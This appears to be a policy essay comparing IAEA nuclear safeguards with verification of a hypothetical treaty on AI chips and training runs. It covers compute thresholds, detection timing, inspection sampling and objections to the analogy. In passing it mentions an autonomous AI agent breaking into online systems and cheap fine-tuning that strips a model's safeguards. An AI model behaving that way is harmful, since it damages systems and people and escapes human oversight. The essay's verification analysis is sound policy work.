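# Information-driven nuclear safeguards as a model for verifying international AI agreements

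## How nuclear inspectors came to assess whole states, and what an AI agreement would ask of them

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states keep their commitments not to use nuclear material for weapons. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the agency worked mostly site by site. A state declared its reactors, its fuel plants and the uranium and plutonium in them, and inspectors checked the declaration. Since the 1990s, the agency has tried to judge each state as a whole, using the state's declarations, its own inspections and any other relevant information it can find or receive from others. Specialists call this information-driven safeguards because the inspection effort and the final judgement depend on everything the agency knows about a state, rather than on a fixed checklist for each facility.

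An international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would face a similar problem. Governments could declare the specialised chips, large data centres and long computations that companies use to build advanced AI systems. Somebody would then have to check the declarations, and an undeclared data centre could matter much more than a miscounted rack in a declared one. Nuclear inspectors learned this from hard experience, and they developed most of their present method in response.

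### What safeguards cover and who runs them

The IAEA describes safeguards as technical measures that let it independently verify a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its Statute authorises it to set up and run these measures, but they apply to a state only once it accepts them in an agreement with the agency.

Safeguards agreements differ in how much they cover. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from a Russian–American expert dialogue, Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues counted 184 states with agreements in August 2020. Of these, 176 were states without nuclear weapons that had accepted comprehensive agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises had voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA applies safeguards only at facilities it selects from those the state offers. Three states outside the treaty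 accepted safeguards only on particular facilities, materials or equipment. The United States and China, the two countries that any serious AI agreement would have to bind, are both in the voluntary group and have never been subject to a comprehensive agreement.

A comprehensive agreement gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The technical aim is timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreement requires that the material be accounted for, open to checking and in peaceful use, but it does not limit how much uranium a state may enrich or how many reactors it may build.

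The Secretariat and the Board of Governors share the work. The Secretariat, the agency's staff under a Director General, plans and carries out inspections and draws a conclusion about each state at the end of every year. According to one IAEA brochure, this work involved 918 staff and contractors from 95 countries, 3,011 field verifications that took 13,612 days, and 1,563 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. The Director General presents the conclusions to the Board, which is made up of 35 member states.

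Inspectors can establish that a state has denied them access, but the governments on the Board decide by majority vote whether to act on that finding. In 2026 the Board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). According to *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa that draws on Reuters and the Associated Press, this was the first such step in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight abstained, and one did not take part because it had not met its financial obligations. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a political instrument.

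### Correct and complete

Comprehensive safeguards agreements have always covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. But before 1991, as Hibbs and colleagues recount, the IAEA concentrated on the material and facilities that states had declared. It planned its work around four numbers: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In its yearly statement, the IAEA generally reported that nobody had diverted any of the material under safeguards, or that inspectors had accounted for all of it.

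In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found nuclear material and facilities that Iraq had never declared, although it had a comprehensive agreement in force. The following year, North Korea submitted its first declaration of nuclear material, and the agency had trouble finding out whether anything was missing from it.

Both cases depended on the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one, which the whole system now relies on. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Suppose a state declares one plant with 100 kilograms of enriched uranium. If inspectors weigh 80 kilograms there, the declaration is incorrect. If they weigh exactly 100 but the state is also running a second, undeclared plant, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and weighing the material at the first plant will not reveal the second, however carefully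 it is done. Hibbs and colleagues stress that the doubts of the early 1990s did not concern the agency's handling of declared material. Inspectors had done that job properly but had not been looking anywhere else.

The agency's statement for 1991 conceded that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", above all at sites that a state had not declared. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA had to provide assurance on both correctness and completeness. Hibbs and colleagues take this as proof that the old limit had been a habit, not a legal rule, which matters for anyone drafting a new agreement. The legal right to look for undeclared activity had been in the text for twenty years, but inspectors lacked the information, access and routine to use it.

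These followed in stages. In the early 1990s the agency changed its rule on when states must submit design information for new facilities. Under the 1976 rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state that accepts the newer rule must submit the information as soon as it decides to build. From January 1996, according to an Arms Control Association fact sheet, the IAEA used its existing authority to add environmental sampling, remote monitoring, and unannounced inspections at key points inside declared facilities. Other steps needed states' consent. In May 1997 the Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state declares more and lets inspectors into more places.

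The protocol remains optional, which is the system's weak point. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had a protocol in force. In the other 47, the agency has the same duty to look for undeclared material but fewer tools for finding it.

The new tools brought a new way of planning. If inspectors grew confident that a state had no hidden plant for turning spent fuel into weapons material, they could check its spent fuel a little less strictly, because the state would have no way to make weapons material from any it diverted. This was the premise of what the IAEA called integrated safeguards, and it works only if someone looks at the state as one system. The agency put the first plan of this kind into effect for a single state in 2001 and began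 using the name "state-level concept" in 2004.

### The five elements

Several governments distrusted the state-level concept and asked what it allowed the agency to do. After a first report in 2013 and a year of consultations, the Secretariat replied in August 2014 with the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards*, which is still the fullest official account. It defines the concept as the general notion of applying safeguards in a way that considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, within the scope of its safeguards agreement. It also breaks the concept into five elements.

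The process starts with three general objectives, which are the same for every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect the diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The Secretariat then derives narrower technical objectives for each state by path analysis, a structured listing of the routes by which that state could get material for a weapon. The technical objectives differ between states because a state with an enrichment plant has routes that a state with one research reactor does not.

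A state-level approach is the agency's internal plan for meeting the objectives in one state. It sets out which measures the agency will use in the field and at headquarters, and a yearly implementation plan puts it into practice. The approach creates no new powers, but it can change how often and how intensively inspectors use the measures that the agreement already allows. The agency consults the state about what will happen on its territory.

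Six state-specific factors determine how far two plans may differ, and the agency calls the list exhaustive. They include the type of agreement in force, the state's technical capabilities, the quality of its system for accounting for nuclear material, and the agency's experience working there. The 2014 document describes all six as objective. Not every government has accepted that description, and Russia's mission to the United Nations still wants the Board to decide on the whole concept.

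The fourth element is the evaluation of all relevant information about a state. The state provides some of it, chiefly its declarations and accounts. The agency's own activities yield measurements, samples, camera footage and inspectors' notes. The rest includes open sources, such as satellite images and scientific papers, and information from third parties, which can include another government's intelligence service. For each state, a group of specialists called the state evaluation group compares all this information and looks for inconsistencies. The IAEA told its members in 2014 that the "overwhelming majority" of information would continue to come from states and its own activities. Information from outside these two sources may be small in volume, but inspectors are unlikely to find a site missing from every declaration unless it first suggests where to look.

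The final step is a yearly conclusion about the state. Before drawing it, the agency must do enough verification, evaluate all the information it holds, and resolve every anomaly and inconsistency it has identified. The agency states that its conclusion provides credible, not absolute, assurance. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For a state without a protocol, its conclusion covers only the declared material. Both conclusions rest on finding no sign of a violation, so their value depends on how thoroughly the agency looked.

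The results for 2025 show that the IAEA demands a lot of evidence before it draws the broader conclusion about a state. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) delivered to the Board in June 2026, reports that 75 states had the conclusion and 63 others, with both agreements in force, were still under evaluation. So only 54 per cent of the states that accepted the full set of tools have received the conclusion, more than a quarter of a century after the agency first drew it. A missing conclusion does not imply guilt. Ukraine went without one because war kept inspectors from some of its declared material, though the agency found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. For several Iranian facilities, the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared. In mid-2025, thirteen states with very small nuclear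 programmes still had an outdated protocol for holders of small quantities. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for these states, because the protocol suspends both their initial report and the agency's right to verify, which leaves it unable to certify that their holdings are still small.

Tailored plans spread quickly after 2014, when 53 states had one. The IAEA (2020) reported 131 at the end of 2019, covering 97 per cent of the material under safeguards in states with comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* gives 133 for the end of 2022. The agency's August 2025 report gives a lower figure of 45 because it counts only plans the agency has written or revised under a newer, more standardised procedure.

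The IAEA (2013) listed among its principles that nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping of what exists and where, is the primary basis for concluding that nobody has diverted declared material. The state-level concept, which assesses a state as a whole, adds other evidence to this accounting but does not replace it. An AI agreement would therefore need something worth accounting for before it could adopt the rest of the approach.

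### The things an AI agreement would count

The obvious candidate is compute, the processing capacity companies use to train and run AI systems. One can measure it as a stock, by counting chips, or as work done, by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A covered chip is an AI chip powerful enough to fall under an agreement's rules; a phone's processor would not qualify. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, with the electricity, cooling and cabling they need to work together on one problem. A training run is the long calculation in which the chips adjust an AI model's internal numbers until it performs well. Frontier training means runs at the scale of the most capable systems. Once trained, a model still needs chips, often of the same type, to answer its users.

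Suppose, for example, that 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Ten times as many chips would do the same work in ten days. An inspector can see a data centre from the road and count the chips inside, but nothing about the building reveals the size of a training run, which is the product of the number of chips, their speed and the time they run.

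From here on, the standard case is a hypothetical treaty called the reference agreement. Each state declares its covered chips, its large data centres and every training run above a threshold, and undeclared ones are banned. Like a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it sets no limit on the total. A state may own as many chips as it likes and train models as large as it likes, provided that it declares them.

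The three general objectives of nuclear safeguards carry over to this agreement with little change. Inspectors would have to detect the removal of declared chips from declared data centres, undeclared training runs on declared chips, and undeclared chips, data centres or runs in the state as a whole. Correctness and completeness also keep their meanings. A state's declaration would be incorrect if it listed 20,000 chips at a site that holds 30,000, and incomplete if it left out the site. The information would again come in three streams: the state's declarations; the inspectorate's visits, counts and instrument readings; and satellite images, trade records, company publications and tips from foreign governments.

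The middle objective, detecting misuse at declared sites, may well carry more weight in an AI agreement than it does in nuclear safeguards. Making a bomb from declared nuclear material usually requires moving or processing the material, which leaves traces at the site. But declared chips can be used for a forbidden training run without being moved, because only the software has to change.

A stricter agreement might include a chip cap, a limit on how many covered chips each state may hold, which would change the inspectors' task again. Under the reference agreement, a government that discovers 50,000 forgotten chips can correct the error by declaring them. If the cap were one million and the government had already declared 980,000, declaring the forgotten chips would put it over the limit. The cap would therefore give states a reason to hide chips, which the reference agreement mostly does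 not. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate losses, because each chip reported as scrapped or exported would make room for another. Inspectors would have to verify departures as carefully as arrivals. The first inventory would also be critical, because any chips missing from it would stay uncounted unless someone found them. North Korea's declaration in 1992 posed the same problem.

Comprehensive safeguards agreements set no ceilings comparable to a cap on chips. The closest nuclear parallel is the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment and stocks. In 2019, the IAEA was verifying Iran's commitments under that plan as a separate task.

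Under a halt to frontier training, chips and data centres would stay lawful, as would most of what runs on them, so whether a state was in violation would depend on what the machines compute. Inspectors could use chip counts to decide where to look, but for little more, and they would need a way to distinguish a large training run from the ordinary business of serving users. They would also need to be quick, because a training run can finish between visits, whereas an illegal stock of chips would still be there the next year. The run in the example above takes 100 days on 10,000 chips and ten days on 100,000, so an inspector who came once a year could easily miss it entirely unless the machines kept records that their owner could not alter. A halt without a cap on chips would also let their number grow, and every increase would shorten the time a violation takes.

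### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have so far agreed to talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a bilateral channel for incidents. SI is the president's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the American and Chinese texts together, and they match closely except on the name and the date. The Chinese text keeps the word AI, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes Beijing's foreign ministry as respecting the American wording, which falls short of adopting it. The Chinese text also places the next exchange in November, while the White House promised it by November, a deadline also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid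 AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). As of early October, the exchange had not taken place.

In the texts that ChinaTechNews.com quotes, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the channel is for communicating about incidents. The texts do not limit chips or training, require either side to declare anything, or provide for inspections. According to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, the announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

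The specialists interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a mechanism for notifying incidents, not comprehensive governance of AI. One of them, consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country.

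The IAEA depends on each state's own system of accounting for nuclear material, and it can hardly verify a declaration that the state has no means of compiling. A government that requires its companies to report accidents has built a small part of a similar system for AI. A register of chips and training runs would require far more from the government, even when nothing has gone wrong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that there is much room to go further for now. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present US-China relationship allows, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe that it can catch up.

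## Compute as the counterpart of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors cannot weigh all material every day, so the IAEA plans inspections around four numbers: how large a loss matters, how soon inspectors must discover it, how likely they should be to discover it, and how often they can tolerate a false alarm. An AI inspectorate would need four equivalent numbers for compute.

### Four numbers for plutonium and uranium

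A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope, or about 28 kilograms of uranium metal at 90 per cent enrichment. Below 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235 because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it. The values allow for manufacturing losses, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

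Detection time is the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) ties it to conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. These worst-case estimates assume that the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and tested every other part of the weapon.

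| Starting material | Conversion time | IAEA goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Their pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 3–12 months | One year |

The agency may relax these goals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

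Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion if one has happened. In 2001 the IAEA used 90 per cent as its "high" level and 20 per cent as its "low" one. The choice determines how much inspectors have to measure. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. To take 8 kilograms, a thief has to empty at least four. If inspectors choose containers at random and always recognise an empty one, the number they must check is

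n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

where N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number the thief has to empty, and β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept. For a detection probability of 90 per cent, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check 88 containers. For 20 per cent they need check only 11.

False-alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has taken any. Measurements are never exact, so the recorded and measured amounts at a plant that handles powders and liquids rarely match to the gram. The agency set this probability at 5 per cent or less in 2001, and its 2022 glossary gives 1 per cent as an example. For a given quality of measurement, lowering the false-alarm probability raises the chance of missing a real theft.

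These numbers came from a panel of technical experts. The standard text for comprehensive agreements requires "timely detection" of "significant quantities" but defines neither term. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the agency left the definitions to the panel, its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 1977, after several years of work, the panel submitted its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The agency still uses the panel's significant quantities.

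Cochran thinks several of them are wrong. He found the conversion time for metal realistic, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. But the one-month goal is longer than that, and in his view even a month is too short for diplomats to stop a state that has already diverted the material. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. By their estimate, a state with advanced skills could make a one-kiloton weapon from one kilogram of plutonium, while a state with poor skills would need six kilograms for a twenty-kiloton weapon.

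According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore explains that the IAEA has not followed because halving the quantity would require about twice as many inspections, at its members' expense. The significant quantity is a planning figure that governments have found they can afford, not a minimum for a bomb or a fact of physics alone. Any compute threshold is likely to become the same kind of planning figure.

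### How long a training run takes

For compute, the closest counterpart to a significant quantity is a threshold: the number of operations above which a training run falls under an agreement's rules. The counterpart to conversion time is the time the run takes:

time = C / (N × f × u)

C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, and f is each chip's peak number of operations per second. Utilisation, u, is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

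At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each perform a combined 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on these chips takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. On 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. Utilisation has a smaller effect. On 10,000 chips, the run takes 386 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 231 days at 50 per cent.

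The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> is close to the peak speed, with 16-bit numbers, of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Adding a tenth for cooling and other overheads gives 1.4 kilowatts, so the site with 10,000 chips draws roughly 14 megawatts and the site with 100,000 draws roughly 140 megawatts.

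Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the same number format, and a server with eight of them draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. The run takes about 129 days on 10,000 B200s, drawing roughly 20 megawatts, or 13 days on 100,000, drawing roughly 200 megawatts. The newer chips also use about a third less electricity for the whole run. The B200 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so switching to them would cut the 129 days to about 64 at the same utilisation. An agreement that counts operations would therefore have to specify the number format, or a state could halve its apparent speed by reporting in the slower one.

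Enrichment works similarly. Engineers measure it in separative work units, and the time a plant needs is the work required divided by the number of centrifuges times the output of each. By Cochran's figures, making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. To do this in a year, a state would need about 2,700 centrifuges of the early P1 design or 18 of an advanced American research model.

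A chip is more like a centrifuge than like plutonium in that it can be reused. Chips that finish one training run are available for another, whereas plutonium that goes into one bomb can't be used in the next. Counting chips therefore measures production capacity, and the count means little unless inspectors weight each chip by its speed.

### Finding a run before it ends

The conversion time for plutonium depends largely on the form of the material, whereas a state sets the length of a training run by choosing how many chips to use. Little can be recovered once the run is over, because the owner can copy the model's weights, a file of numbers, onto ordinary storage devices. Inspectors who reach a plutonium store a week late may still find the metal in a workshop, but a week after a training run they may find idle chips, with any number of copies of the model elsewhere.

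Timely detection would therefore have to mean detecting a run before it ends. The IAEA's one-month goal for separated plutonium would be barely fast enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and far too slow for the same run on 100,000 B200s. If inspectors visited once a year, on a random date, and could recognise a forbidden run only while it was under way, they would have a 79 per cent chance of catching a run that takes 289 days and an 8 per cent chance of catching one that takes 29 days.

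Making evidence last longer would improve detection more than adding visits would. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event from how often inspectors act and how long traces of the event persist. If AI chips kept tamper-proof records for two years, an annual visit would be soon enough to establish that a training run had happened, but not to stop it.

Sampling is in one respect easier for compute than for plutonium, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, while a thief can take a significant quantity of plutonium from four containers out of 200. If a state secretly uses 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at a declared site for a training run, each chip that inspectors pick at random has a one-in-ten chance of being part of it. If they pick 22 chips, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is part of the run.

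That figure covers only selection, the chance of looking in the right place. The IAEA also counts identification, the chance that the method recognises a defect when inspectors examine it. An instrument can tell a dummy fuel assembly from a real one by its radiation, but a chip in a training run performs much the same arithmetic as a chip answering users. If the test recognises training only half the time and each check is independent, inspectors need to check 45 chips instead of 22. But if the operator has found a way to disguise the run, it will probably work on every chip, in which case checking more chips will not help.

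False alarms could also be a heavier burden. Suppose states declare 300 large data centres and inspectors test each one every month. Those 3,600 tests a year would produce about 36 false alarms if the false-alarm probability were 1 per cent, and 180 if it were 5 per cent. Someone would have to resolve each one with a government that had done nothing wrong, and probably with a company worried about its trade secrets.

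### Why the quantity drifts

Eight kilograms of plutonium can do no more today than in 1977, but the same number of operations produces a better AI model every year because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later, and the site with 10,000 H100s can train it in about 96 days instead of 289. The chance of catching the training run with one random visit then falls from 79 to 26 per cent, even if the state adds no chips. If the state replaces its H100s with B200s in the meantime, the run takes 43 days.

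Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from a decade of language models that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed after a year is about a third of what it was, and the range is from less than a fifth to a little over a half. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of this gain came from methods that help mainly in large training runs, and that efficiency in small models had improved far more slowly. If they are right, a fixed threshold weakens more slowly for a small hidden site than the eight-month estimate implies. Neither estimate fully covers the gains from improving a model after its main training run.

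The thresholds in recent laws and proposals differ by up to a factor of a hundred. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the duties on developers began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both laws impose duties such as risk assessment and reporting above their thresholds, rather than banning training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

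With H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the three thresholds give inspectors very different amounts of time:

| Threshold | 1,000 chips (1.4 MW) | 10,000 chips (14 MW) | 100,000 chips (140 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A low threshold leaves more room for progress in algorithms. At Epoch's central estimate of the rate of progress, what takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about four and a half years, with a plausible range of under three years to almost eight. But a low threshold also brings much smaller sites within the rules, and these are harder to see from outside.

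Governments could instead lower the threshold on a schedule or let a technical body revise it. The European Commission already has the power to amend the number in the AI Act. MIRI's *Summary* of verification mechanisms, from March 2026, accepts that states would eventually have to change what qualifies as AI compute as algorithms improve. Each revision would bring more companies and sites under inspection and raise the objection about cost that Moore describes for plutonium. For almost fifty years, the IAEA has used quantities that its harshest critics consider eight times too high. A compute threshold that was right at signature would be off by the same factor after two years if better algorithms halved the compute needed every eight months.

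### The case against the comparison

Several specialists reject the comparison between compute and nuclear material. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepts that IAEA safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but considers them a poor model for regulating artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most tasks. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the most detailed case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, arguing that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that nobody can restrict its inputs the way governments restrict plutonium, and that its strategic value grows by degrees.

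The generality of compute is the hardest of these points to answer. Nuclear reactions have a few uses, chiefly electricity and bombs, but the chips used to train frontier models are also used to recommend films and discover drugs. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, because a reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. They argue that AI systems have no such line, since a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

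They draw the line between civilian and military nuclear technology too sharply. Cochran points out that a state can reconfigure a declared centrifuge plant, built to make reactor fuel, to produce weapons-grade uranium, and that Japan operated a declared reprocessing plant under safeguards. Misuse leaves physical evidence, which helps nuclear inspectors. Centrifuge plants almost inevitably release tiny particles, and environmental samples of these particles show how far the operator has enriched the uranium. Chips release nothing comparable. Inspectors could still count them, but because compute has so many uses, the count would be a weak guide to what the owner is doing with the chips.

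Software can also be copied freely. Klyman and Piliero observe that moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across a border is relatively easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises a similar argument, that AI is too intangible to safeguard like nuclear material. This is a good reason not to build an agreement around finding and confiscating forbidden models, but it is a weaker objection to verifying the training run, which needs many machines running for weeks. Klyman and Piliero are sceptical of the comparison overall, but they accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs and that only a limited number of countries make chips powerful enough to train advanced models.

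*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals for an agency that would monitor advanced chips and verify their use, as the IAEA does with uranium. People who favour controls on compute do so mainly because of the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. MIRI recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres, partly because new chips come from only a few factories, where inspectors could begin counting them.

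Horowitz and Kahn give three answers to this argument. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. The dominance of a few firms is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. And developers can make up for some of the missing chips with better algorithms. They conclude that compute is not excludable, meaning that nobody can reliably deny it to others. Since they see the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, they expect an AI version to fail.

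Their conclusion applies to an agreement that tries to keep chips away from some countries. The reference agreement, like comprehensive safeguards, does not rely on denying access, so Chinese factories would be one more place to count chips. Smuggling remains a serious problem, because a smuggled chip may be missing from every declaration. But the evidence of smuggling comes from a period when China was a target of export controls and had no treaty obligation to report what it received. That evidence shows that private firms and traders will evade restrictions, but it is less informative about whether a government would hide chips it was allowed to own.

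Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's value increases by degrees, which calls into question whether compute can have an equivalent of the significant quantity. They observe that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. The significant quantity for nuclear material therefore marks a real threshold, the first bomb. AI has no such threshold, because a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is almost as good as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>, and a model made with a better method may surpass both. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could one day create a similar jump by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

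The nuclear threshold is also imprecise, since the estimates Cochran cites for the plutonium needed for a weapon vary by a factor of six. A rough figure can still help inspectors plan. But a state with slightly less than 8 kilograms of plutonium may have no bomb, whereas staying just below a compute threshold still leaves a state with a model nearly as capable as the forbidden one. MIRI, which supports controls on compute, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for what a model can do. Inspectors can use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine, but they cannot conclude that every run below it is harmless.

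### Post-training and heavy use

Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after its main run, and it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Suppose an agreement sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a company declares a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and then uses another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on post-training. If the agreement counts the two stages separately, neither exceeds the threshold, though their total does. California's law avoids this loophole by adding later training to the original total.

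Adding up the stages works only if inspectors know where the model came from. According to Klyman and Piliero, many models just one generation behind the leaders are free to download. A state that starts with one of these benefits from all the compute someone else used to train it. Likewise, by Cochran's figures, a state that starts with fresh reactor fuel at 4 per cent enrichment, and is willing to waste some of it, can make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium with about 900 separative work units instead of 5,400. Safeguards deal with this by covering the reactor fuel as well as the bomb material, but no inspectorate can account for every copy of a downloaded model.

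MIRI's draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on post-training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100s reach that limit in 29 days and draw about 140 kilowatts. Inspectors would have to find a site one-hundredth the size of the smaller site in the original example. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less compute. Klyman and Piliero describe this kind of fine-tuning as easy and inexpensive, and any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary software businesses.

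Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, would also be harder to recognise. The model produces many attempts at a problem, and the developers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which looks very similar to serving users. MIRI would have inspectors watch for heavy traffic between groups of chips as one sign of large-scale training, but producing the attempts needs much less of this traffic.

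A training threshold does not cover the use of a finished model, however heavy. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers it learned in training) for each token, a word or part of a word, that it produces. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. If the 10,000 H100s from the original example run this model at 10 per cent utilisation, they produce about 5 million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies working at once at 50 tokens per second each. Without any training run to declare, the site can immediately put these copies to work on cyberattacks or weapons research, whereas it would need 289 days to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

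Here a count of chips is more useful than a count of training operations, because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on. Horowitz and Kahn expect that if freely available models prove good enough for most military and commercial purposes, states will have far less reason to amass large stocks of chips. That would be true of a state that needed only a few copies, but one that wanted 100,000 would still need thousands of chips, which inspectors could count. A small group that wants one copy to help design a pathogen needs only a single server, and neither a training threshold nor a national inventory of chips would reveal what it was doing.

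## Assessing a state through its possible routes to a violation

A compute threshold defines which training runs matter, but inspectors still have to decide where in a country to look for them. The IAEA handles the same problem for nuclear material with acquisition path analysis, in which it lists the routes a state could take to obtain weapon material and derives its technical objectives for that state from the list.

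### From a fuel cycle to an inspection plan

Analysts start with what the agency knows about a state's nuclear fuel cycle, meaning its mines, plants, reactors, stocks of material and technical skills. They can compare this with the agency's physical model, a catalogue of the processes that lead to weapons-usable material and the signs each one is likely to leave. They then list every route that is technically plausible for that state.

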